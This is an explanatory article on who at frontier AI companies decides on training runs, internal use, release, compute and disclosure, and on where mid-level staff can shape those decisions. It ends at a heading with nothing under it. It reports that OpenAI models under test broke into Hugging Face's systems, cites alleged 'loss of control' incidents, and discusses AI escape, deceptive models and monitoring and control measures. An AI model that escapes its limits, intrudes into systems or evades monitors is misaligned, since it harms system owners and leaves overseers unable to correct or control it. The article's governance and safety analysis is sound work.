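# Which decisions AI company staff can influence as systems approach transformative capability

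## How a frontier model is built and where decisions fall

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, including by automating AI research. A few companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. They are working toward it by building a series of frontier models, which are models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. For each model, a company decides whether to start the training run and whether to stop it, whether its own staff may use the model, whether to release it, how much computing power and how many people to give to safety work, and what to tell governments.

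Executives hold the formal power over these decisions. They are the chief executive and the few officers and board members who can approve or block something for the whole company. Sign-off is their approval for a step that cannot go ahead without it. Mid-level staff are the researchers, engineers, evaluators, policy staff and team leads who have no company-wide power of approval. They do most of the work that executives review before signing off.

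An evaluator builds and runs tests of what a model can do and whether it stays within its instructions. A training engineer sets up training runs, watches them and fixes them when they break. An on-call monitor reads alerts when a model already in use does something suspicious. At Anthropic, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, software flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. A safety team lead runs a group that develops safeguards or assembles safety evidence, and has to argue for the chips and hires it needs. Policy staff draft the company's published rules and deal with officials.

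### From compute budget to incident report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, working out what to try next). In the planning stage, which comes first, researchers try out ideas at small scale while the company has to decide how much compute (time on specialised chips) the next model will get and how much will go to everything else, including safety research. A safety team that gets no compute at this stage will probably find it harder to get any once a large training run has begun.

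Then comes pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large dataset. It predicts each fragment of text from the fragments before it, and the training software keeps adjusting the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the predictions improve. Engineers call one continuous process of this kind a training run. A common yardstick for progress is perplexity. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the fragment that actually comes $i$-th in a test text of $N$ fragments, then

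$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model would have a perplexity of 1 if it predicted every fragment with certainty, and 10 if it could never narrow the choice below ten equally likely fragments. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI proposed in November 2026 to define capability thresholds by perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and to let developers go past each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient.

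*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) describes pre-training as the most expensive and slowest stage in building a large language model, so starting it is a major decision. Stopping halfway is also awkward, because the company has already committed the chips and has only a half-trained model to show for them.

Reinforcement learning also proceeds in runs. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a reported software bug. A program scores each attempt, for example by checking whether the software's own tests now pass, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The companies' safety frameworks, their published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides, were slow to cover this stage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded in September 2026 that the older frameworks had dealt mainly with the deployment of finished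 models. He said that OpenAI now prepares a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to raise a model's capabilities meaningfully, as described in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a run or deployment is acceptably safe. Because people have to write the case and supply the evidence, the new practice gives mid-level staff a document to debate before the run starts.

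Evaluators can test a model at any stage, though they usually run the fullest round of tests before release. Some tests stay the same from model to model. Anthropic gives each new Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Other tests become too easy for newer models. METR, a nonprofit, measures how long a task an AI system can complete. It found that the figure for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, but it would need new tasks to be much more precise. When a test can't measure a model's full ability, evaluators have to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold in the safety framework,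 and competent evaluators may disagree. The company then publishes its account of the model's capabilities, tests and risks in a system card.

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety research organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), points out that the internal version may have different safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers get, and that staff can use it for the company's most valuable job, research on the next model. The company therefore has to decide whether to allow internal use, by whom and for which work. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced an experimental limit on the work allowed, under which the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more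 capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

External deployment is the release of a model to customers or the public, in full or to a limited group. The decision is often about how widely to release it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic released new models in September and November 2026 but held some newer ones back from general release until it had better classifiers, which are programs that detect misuse.

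Incident reporting is listed last by convention, but it applies at every stage, since a model can escape its limits during training or testing as well as after release. When a monitor or an engineer detects a problem, someone decides how serious it is, and the company decides whether to tell a customer, a regulator or the public. Amodei wants federal law to require public reports of serious incidents. According to UA.News, he also wants the law to require a risk assessment before each new training of a model and before its internal use, whereas earlier practice focused mostly on commercial release. Such a law would add formal checkpoints to training and internal use, the stages outsiders see least.

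### Decisions taken before outsiders know the model exists

The stages overlap because a company uses its newest model internally before releasing it, sometimes for months, and much of that use is research on the model's successor. For example, Amodei wrote on X, in a post that Tech Trenches cites, that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. In March, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without any AI model. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, but the model was still speeding up AI research well before most people could try it.

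METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and development, and in November it described three unreleased models whose training runs had finished in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews and deserves little weight as a measurement. The dates are firmer, and they indicate that Anthropic decided at least three times to finish training a model and let people use it for research before any release.

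Anyone who follows only released models can therefore misread the pace of AI progress. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argued that the recent speed-up is visible only when you count internal models too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a similar view from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He said that most of the research happens within the frontier companies, so external observers and policymakers find it hard to get a strong sense of how fast it is moving.

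The people who can object in time to decisions about budgets, training runs and internal use are therefore mostly employees. The main exception is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a company's staff, systems or documents. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, a recent and voluntary arrangement. By the time a model is released, however, customers, regulators and journalists have something to examine, or soon will, and an employee who raises a concern may no longer be the only one raising it.

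### How much of the research the models now do

As of December 2026, the companies describe AI as doing a large and growing part of their research under human direction. Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. It says that in August Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, by Anthropic's account, and did none of it fully autonomously. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" toward building an AI researcher by March 2028. It also says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Amodei announced in an essay, covered by the Associated Press, that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model from November until at least January.

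Here, "leads" means level AL4 on a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute, that Anthropic uses to grade its work. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where no human is in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The 26% therefore refers to work that a person still assigned and supervised. Mint reports that Anthropic worked out the shares from Slack messages and other internal records, so the figure depends on how well those records reflect who did what.

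Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This figure measures only the quantity of code, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. The company also says its models lack judgement about which goals to pursue. It tried to measure one part of that judgement using 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone off on a detour. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude that could see how the session had turned out then judged whether the human or the model had made the better choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments where the human had chosen badly and used a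 Claude model as the judge, the result cannot show that Claude has better research judgement than its users, but it is some evidence that the gap is closing.

Anthropic expects people to stop writing code and only review it, and warns that human review will become the bottleneck if they cannot review as fast as Claude writes. A mid-level engineer who supervises ten times as much work sees less of each piece, but may be the only person who has looked at it.

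METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest to an outside check. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that a faster build-up of training compute did not explain it. Readers cannot retrace the argument because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

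Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met this threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it stated in a filing with the US securities regulator that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, observes that these statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined Anthropic's August account of those risks, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July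 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

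## Who signs off at each company

When evaluators conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, more senior people decide what to do next. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision, though the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the decision involves the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in some cases the board and an independent trust must also agree. Google DeepMind sends the decision to internal councils. The companies have written much more detailed rules for releases than for training or internal use, and almost nothing about how to divide compute.

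### OpenAI's path from test result to decision

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches the Critical threshold if it would create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development.

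Before OpenAI releases a model, evaluators run automated tests on a version that almost never refuses a request, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. They put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model.

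If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, matches each with safeguards, gives evidence of how well those safeguards work and assesses the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes or a more restricted release.

The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership may decide without the group's recommendation, so the group can't hold up a launch by withholding it (OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster"). Leadership also picks the group's chair, who has the last word inside the group. It appoints members for one-year terms, so a member who opposes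 a launch that the chief executive wants is opposing the person who decides on reappointment.

The group makes some decisions itself. It approves the threat models (accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm) and decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear. OpenAI also promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. This lets an engineer outside the review find out whether leadership followed the advice.

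Evaluators probably have more influence than their place in this sequence suggests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 that addresses Californian and European law, says the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. An evaluator may therefore be able to trigger stronger safeguards without proving that a model is dangerous. But the final determination is a judgement on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and senior people can easily discount a sloppy test.

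OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement allow a lot of acceleration before development has to stop. A model reaches High if, compared with 2024, its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The only specific requirement at that level is tighter security. A model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research-scientist agent, or if it lets the company make a generational improvement (such as from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Development should then halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A company whose models tripled its pace of progress would be past Anthropic's threshold of a doubling but short of the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

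### What OpenAI's board can reverse

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the company's Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports. Only the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

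In October 2025, the committee gained the power to require safety measures, including halting a release, even where the framework's thresholds would permit the release. This power comes from the terms on which the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The terms also require the corporation's directors to put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions.

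The committee has explicit power to halt releases. To stop a training run or take a model away from internal users, it would have to argue that this was a required safety measure, or persuade the full board to act. It's hard to know how much the power to halt releases matters in practice, since Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever used it. The committee also depends heavily on what leadership and staff send it, so a Safeguards Report that plays down a weakness could mislead the board as well as the chief executive.

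### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models became Critical, but it didn't do so in time. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On August 7 OpenAI determined that Astra, a different, still unreleased model, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. On August 18 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

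On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model, using the existing framework. Four weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. So OpenAI made its first decisions about a Critical model while the rules for such models were partly in blog posts. The Safety Advisory Group reviews each proposed change to the framework's text, but that review does not cover practices that exist only in a post.

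Some of the new practices give staff more power than the framework does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so the people on call don't need to persuade an executive first.

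*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November that can cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. OpenAI also requires every research job in which a model works as an agent (taking actions as well as answering questions) to link to an approved safety case. Whoever approves those safety cases now has power over everyday research, long before any decision about release.

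OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) is the latest account of the process. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. OpenAI adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. This wording is weaker than the 2025 text, under which the group assesses every deployment the framework covers. One explanation is that the company now has more checkpoints than a group of senior leaders can handle, so less senior staff settle the routine ones. If so, mid-level staff decide more than they used to, but a contested case could get through without senior attention.

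It is also unclear whether the team that supplies the evidence still exists. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The answer matters for the rules as well as the tests, because the head of preparedness is one of the few people who may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. The others are the Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. Anyone else who wants to improve a rule needs one of them to propose the change.

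### Anthropic's two officers, board and trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, its fifth version in less than five months. Version 3.0, released in February, was a complete rewrite and introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the danger from all its deployed models and explains why it continues to develop and deploy them.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of implementing the policy. Under version 2, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether the company's tests and safeguards were good enough to go ahead. Version 3 adds a further approval for one kind of case, which suggests these two still approve the rest.

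Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if it rests partly on low marginal risk, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Marginal risk is the danger that Anthropic's models add to what would exist anyway because of other developers. The extra check seems sensible. In a race, it is easy to argue that someone else will build the technology anyway, and executives who want to keep up with a competitor aren't well placed to judge that argument.

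OpenAI's framework contains a version of the same argument. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. But the clause doesn't require the board's consent, so the decision stays with the chief executive unless the board steps in.

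The Trust is an independent body whose five initial trustees Anthropic chose for their backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic designed it so that trustees would have no financial interest in the company and could elect a majority of its board within four years. Anthropic (2026) reports in its policy change log that version 3.2, in April, gave the Trust three further rights: to request an external review of a Risk Report, to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and to receive regular briefings. None of these rights lets the Trust block a release by itself. Outside the marginal-risk cases, its main leverage is choosing directors, which is slow compared with the weeks a company takes to decide on a launch.

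The policy requires a delay only in limited circumstances, but version 3.1 made it clearer that Anthropic can pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. An employee who wants a pause can therefore argue for it on its merits, without having to show that the company would otherwise break its own rules. In March Anthropic also published an updated policy on reporting violations and protecting the people who report them. It lets employees ask informally about a possible violation. This could help someone who only wants to know whether a planned step needs sign-off, since asking a question is much easier than making an accusation.

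Version 3.4 took effect four months before Anthropic's stock listing in November 2026, so it can't be used to tell whether the listing changed anyone's role. A change in ownership would be most likely to affect the Trust. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Whether public investors could ever be part of that supermajority depends on the voting rights that the company's charter gives their shares. The Responsible Scaling Officer's role is more likely to be changed by the policy's next revision than by the listing.

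### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on committees. Under the February 2025 version, a model that reaches an alert threshold needs a response plan approved by corporate bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The September 2025 version extended safety-case reviews, which had previously preceded external launches, to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. It is hard for an employee to know which council will hear a case and whose view will prevail if two disagree. But a well-prepared researcher has several committee members to try to persuade, whereas one person makes the final decision at OpenAI.

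Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, gives the release decision to a leadership team that can approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. xAI's August 2025 risk management framework makes "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular dangers, but that responsibility doesn't necessarily include the right to stop a launch. Someone considering a safety job at either company has good reason to ask who has that right.

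### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Signing was voluntary and no court can enforce the accord, although Trump called it "morally binding".

OpenAI has had its board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, since 2024, so the auditor could make more difference. A framework's approval steps happen inside the company, and an outsider with access to the records could check whether they took place and whether the reports supported the decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its November agreements with four outside assessors (a form of embedded evaluation) to its commitments under the Accord. So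 the Accord has had some effect, or at least has given OpenAI a public reason for something it was already inclined to do.

State law has more force. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had also negotiated the 2025 restructuring terms, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that the company's culture put growth and fast development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which gives staff and executives a reason to care about what is written in a Safeguards Report or a recommendation.

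### Six decisions and the gaps in the rules

The table follows OpenAI's rules and adds Anthropic where its policy assigns a role to a named body. "Not stated" means neither of OpenAI's two frameworks assigns the role.

| Decision | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start training | Safety Advisory Group for a Critical model; otherwise not stated | Chief executive or designee for a Critical model; otherwise not stated | Board for a Critical model; otherwise not stated |
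| Stop a run | Monitoring system raises the alert | Safety, security and research teams, under the practice of August 2026 | Not stated |
| Internal use | Safety Advisory Group, for agents that substantially advance the frontier | Chief executive or designee | Board |
| Release | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee. At Anthropic, the board and Trust must also approve if the case rests partly on marginal risk | Board; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release |
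| Compute split | Safety Advisory Group, for investments that future models will need; overall split not stated | Chief executive or designee, for work under the framework; overall split not stated | Board, for work under the framework; overall split not stated |
| Disclosure | Not stated for incidents. At Anthropic, the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report | Not stated | Not stated |

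When the rules don't say who makes a decision, it usually falls to whoever runs the project or holds the budget, under the chief executive's general authority. An employee who objects then can't argue that a required sign-off is missing and has to win the argument on its merits. But the decision may also be made at a lower level than an assigned one, where a team lead can settle it in a conversation.

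The most consequential gap is that, below the Critical threshold, neither framework requires anyone's approval to start a training run. OpenAI's newer requirement for safety cases fills part of this gap, but both frameworks predate it, so they have no rule on who approves a safety case or what happens when reviewers disagree.

The frameworks leave a narrower gap around stopping a run. On-call teams may pause an activity, but the frameworks name nobody who can overrule them or who must agree before work resumes. A paused run leaves expensive chips idle, and the pressure to restart will probably fall on the people who stopped it. A written rule on who approves a restart would protect them from that pressure.

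OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend long-term investments in safety, and the chief executive has to fund work under the framework, but no rule sets how much the company should spend on safety overall. Technical requirements can still change how much compute goes to safety. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. Engineers who wrote the monitoring requirement, or showed that it was feasible, affected how compute was allocated without a vote.

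Under OpenAI's incident response plan, teams investigate what happened, and the company then decides whether the law requires a report. Its subsidiary OpenAI OpCo is responsible for compliance with California's law, and another subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, for compliance with the European code of practice. The Frontier Governance Framework sets the threshold for severe harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. An engineer who knows only the higher threshold could therefore dismiss an event that the company's lawyers would want to know about.

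## How to judge whether staff can change a decision

Formal rules specify who signs a decision, but other people do much of the work before the signature and nearly all of it afterwards. To judge whether staff can change the outcome, it helps to split the decision into six parts: writing the rule in advance, producing the evidence, recommending what to do, signing, carrying the decision out, and reporting on it. For each part, the four questions are who does it, when it becomes too late to influence, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the result would be different if someone else did it.

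### The six parts of a release decision

The table gives typical answers to three of these questions for a frontier model release, though details vary between companies. It leaves out whether someone else would have produced the same result, because that depends on the person.

| Part | Who usually does it | When it closes | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Policy and safety staff draft it; executives adopt it | Before tests of the model begin | Yes, at the next revision, which may come too late for this model |
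| Producing the evidence | Evaluators and engineers | When reviewers receive the report | Staff can rerun a test if the schedule allows |
| Recommending | Senior safety staff or an advisory group | When the executive decides | Yes, until then |
| Signing | An executive | At signature | The executive or the board can withdraw the model, but not the harm it has already done |
| Carrying out | Engineers and on-call monitors | When the company retires the model | Often, by changing a setting |
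| Reporting | Evaluators, policy staff and lawyers draft; executives approve | At publication or a legal deadline | The company can issue a correction |

An executive does only one of these parts alone, and staff do all or part of each of the other five. By the time the case reaches the executive, staff have usually settled which dangers the tests cover, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and which options the recommendation includes. But staff have less power than a simple count of the parts suggests, because executives can reject a year's work in an afternoon and also choose who produces the evidence and how long they get.

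Closing times matter because staff can raise a good objection too late. Someone who thinks a rule is too lax may have months to say so before the company has a model that a stricter rule would hold back. Once the model exists, colleagues will probably treat a proposal to tighten the rule as an attempt to stop a launch. The way a decision is carried out stays open to change longest and gets the least attention. An engineer who sets the sensitivity of a misuse detector can make an approved release stricter or looser, and the executive who approved the release may never look at that setting.

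Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that it is a mistake to picture a large company as one decision maker with one objective. Above roughly 1,000 people, he said, a company has to delegate. Busy decision makers listen to advisers, and other people look after particular interests, such as security or legal risk. A decision moves up to more senior people if it is important enough or if enough people disagree about it. An objection can therefore move a decision from a team lead whom the objector could have persuaded to a vice-president who has never met them, though objecting may still be worthwhile.

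Nanda also described how most of the people who improve safety at Google DeepMind work. A few senior people deal with the rest of the company, and researchers support them by showing that a technique works, reducing its cost, checking for side effects or building it. He said decision makers find it much easier to say "Yes, we will accept the code you have already written for us." In terms of the six parts, these researchers produce the evidence and start carrying out the decision before anyone has signed.

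It is hardest to tell whether the result would differ if someone else did the work. Nanda thinks a safety team can make a difference, because companies rarely employ anyone to look across the whole organisation for things it has missed. He used to assume that someone else would already be working on any measure that made money and that nobody would allow one that didn't, but he now thinks this is very wrong. Many safety measures have no opponents, yet they happen late or never unless a safety team takes them on. Commercial pressure eventually gets people to fix visible problems, but they do so in a hurry and by the usual method of training the model on more examples of good behaviour. Nanda doubts that this would work on a model that deceives people. So even if someone else would eventually have done the work, starting early may determine whether the company has a better method ready.

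80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, argues in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that a job offer is some evidence that the employer expects better work from the person it chose, and that high salaries suggest talent is scarce. Both points weaken the claim that one person's work at an AI company makes no difference because the next applicant would do the same. The reasoning also applies to harmful work, so an engineer who claims to be irreplaceable on a safety team can't easily dismiss their effect on a team that makes models more powerful.

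### Comparing two uses of three months

Suppose an engineer has three months to spare and two ideas for using them. All the numbers in this example are invented. The engineer could argue for a pause in training, with a 0.5% chance of gaining 100 units of risk reduction. Or they could write a test that every training run must pass, with a 20% chance of gaining 5 units. Each percentage is the chance that the engineer's own effort brings about the gain. Multiplying the chances by the gains gives

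$$\text{arguing for a pause: } 0.005 \times 100 = 0.5 \qquad \text{writing the test: } 0.20 \times 5 = 1.0$$

The test comes out ahead by a factor of two. For the pause to draw level, its chance of success would have to be

$$p^* = \frac{0.20 \times 5}{100} = 0.01$$

or 1%. The choice of unit makes no difference to the comparison. A pause is worth 20 times as much as the test in this example, but the test is 40 times as likely to succeed.

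Small changes can reverse the answer. If there is a 60% chance that a colleague would have written an equally good test anyway, the engineer adds only 0.4 units by writing it, and arguing for the pause is better. A test can also do harm by giving false reassurance. If there is a 5% chance that it leads to a mistake that does 10 units of harm, the expected value of writing the test falls from 1.0 to 0.5, and the two options tie. Arguing for a pause could do harm too, for example if the engineer's colleagues stop listening to them on smaller matters.

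The calculation also assumes that the engineer acts alone. If twenty engineers arguing together had a 30% chance of securing the pause, they would gain 30 units in expectation, or 1.5 each, which is more than the expected gain from the test. The two options also don't always compete, because a run that fails a well-made test may be the best argument anyone in the company has for a pause.

The engineer can check some of these inputs. They can ask colleagues whether anyone else plans to write the test, and count how many of the team's earlier tests the company made compulsory, which gives a rough basis for the 20%. Nobody can measure the 0.5%, because attempts to win a pause are rare and differ from one another. Reliably telling a 0.5% success rate from a 1% rate would take more than a thousand comparable attempts, and the better choice between the test and the pause changes within that range.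 Nobody can measure the 100 or the 5 either, because if a catastrophe doesn't happen, there is no record of which precaution prevented it. The engineer can still work out what they would have to believe to prefer the pause, and then ask colleagues whether they believe it.

### Ten people in an unsympathetic company

The invented engineer works at a company that might adopt a new test. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris considered a less promising workplace. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. He began with the standard he would expect of a careful company, which is less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in their first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if a model tries hard to defeat the safeguards. He thought competition would probably stop companies from meeting it. The company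 in his scenario is rushed, bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. Ten people on its staff are seriously worried about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Everyone else voices concern about AI risk in general without acting on it, and gives little thought to misalignment.

Shlegeris assumed that the company resembles many startups, in which people who are willing to do a job are mostly free to do it. The ten have little political capital, so letting them continue must be easier for the company than firing them. Their safety measures must use few resources (he imagined them having 3% of the company's compute, which critics thought far too generous) and be very easy for other people to comply with, because the company will drop any measure that gets in the way of someone else's work. Within their own team, the ten can make things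 as complicated as they like.

He gave the ten the same jobs that a responsible company would do at larger scale: gathering concrete evidence of risk so that colleagues are more willing to act, adding safeguards that make an escape or other serious problem less likely, and doing research aimed at a model that people could reasonably trust with important work. In all of these jobs, the ten produce evidence or carry out work. They don't expect to approve anything themselves, and they avoid measures that would need approval from someone unsympathetic.

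The essay's main conclusion is that ten such people are much better than none, provided they are thoughtful. It also advises outsiders, since many more people who share these worries will work outside the company than inside it. Outsiders can develop techniques that are ready for the ten to use. If a single careless company leads, more responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the leader could adopt. If several companies are equally advanced and some are careless, worried staff at the careless ones should focus on preventing a catastrophe there and leave public research to people elsewhere.

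Several readers objected that the ten would achieve less than this. One, drawing on experience at Google, argued that almost every useful measure affects other people's work. He said that systems that only just work are easy to break, and that the ten would have to pester colleagues to find out what was going on. He made a partial exception for monitoring that checks staff's use of a model after the fact, because it interrupts people less. He also pointed out that the ten might not be well chosen, and that ten safety researchers picked at random would probably not accomplish much. Another reader thought the company might decide that worried people cause trouble and stop hiring them, or might move its most sensitive work into a small trusted group.

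These objections suggest that the argument depends heavily on who the ten are. Nanda similarly told Wiblin that some people could do a lot of good at a company with little interest in safety, but that many would not. He thought such a job would suit people who know how to get things done in an organisation, create their own opportunities, don't mind working with colleagues they disagree with, and can keep a view that nobody around them shares. The number of safety staff already at a company also matters. Shlegeris usually advises worried staff against leaving a company with very few safety people, depending on their skills, but he said this reasoning didn't apply to Anthropic, where many others would try to put reasonable safeguards in place.

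By June 2026 Shlegeris had become less keen on the approach. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, he still thought it reasonably likely that a few employees using techniques that require little sacrifice from their company would be an important source of safety. But he now put more weight on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices, and he worried that he had spent too much time on how best to use weak influence and too little on how to cause major changes. In the invented example, that would mean taking the pause more seriously.

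He also described two ways employees can influence a company. Valuable employees who might quit can negotiate. The company concedes a certain amount, and they choose the changes that reduce risk most for that amount. Because they work there, they can also check whether the company keeps its word. But if the company is responding to criticism from employees who haven't thought much about the subject, it will choose whatever calms them with the smallest concession, and the staff will have changed a decision without making anyone safer.

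### Whether safety staff only lend respectability

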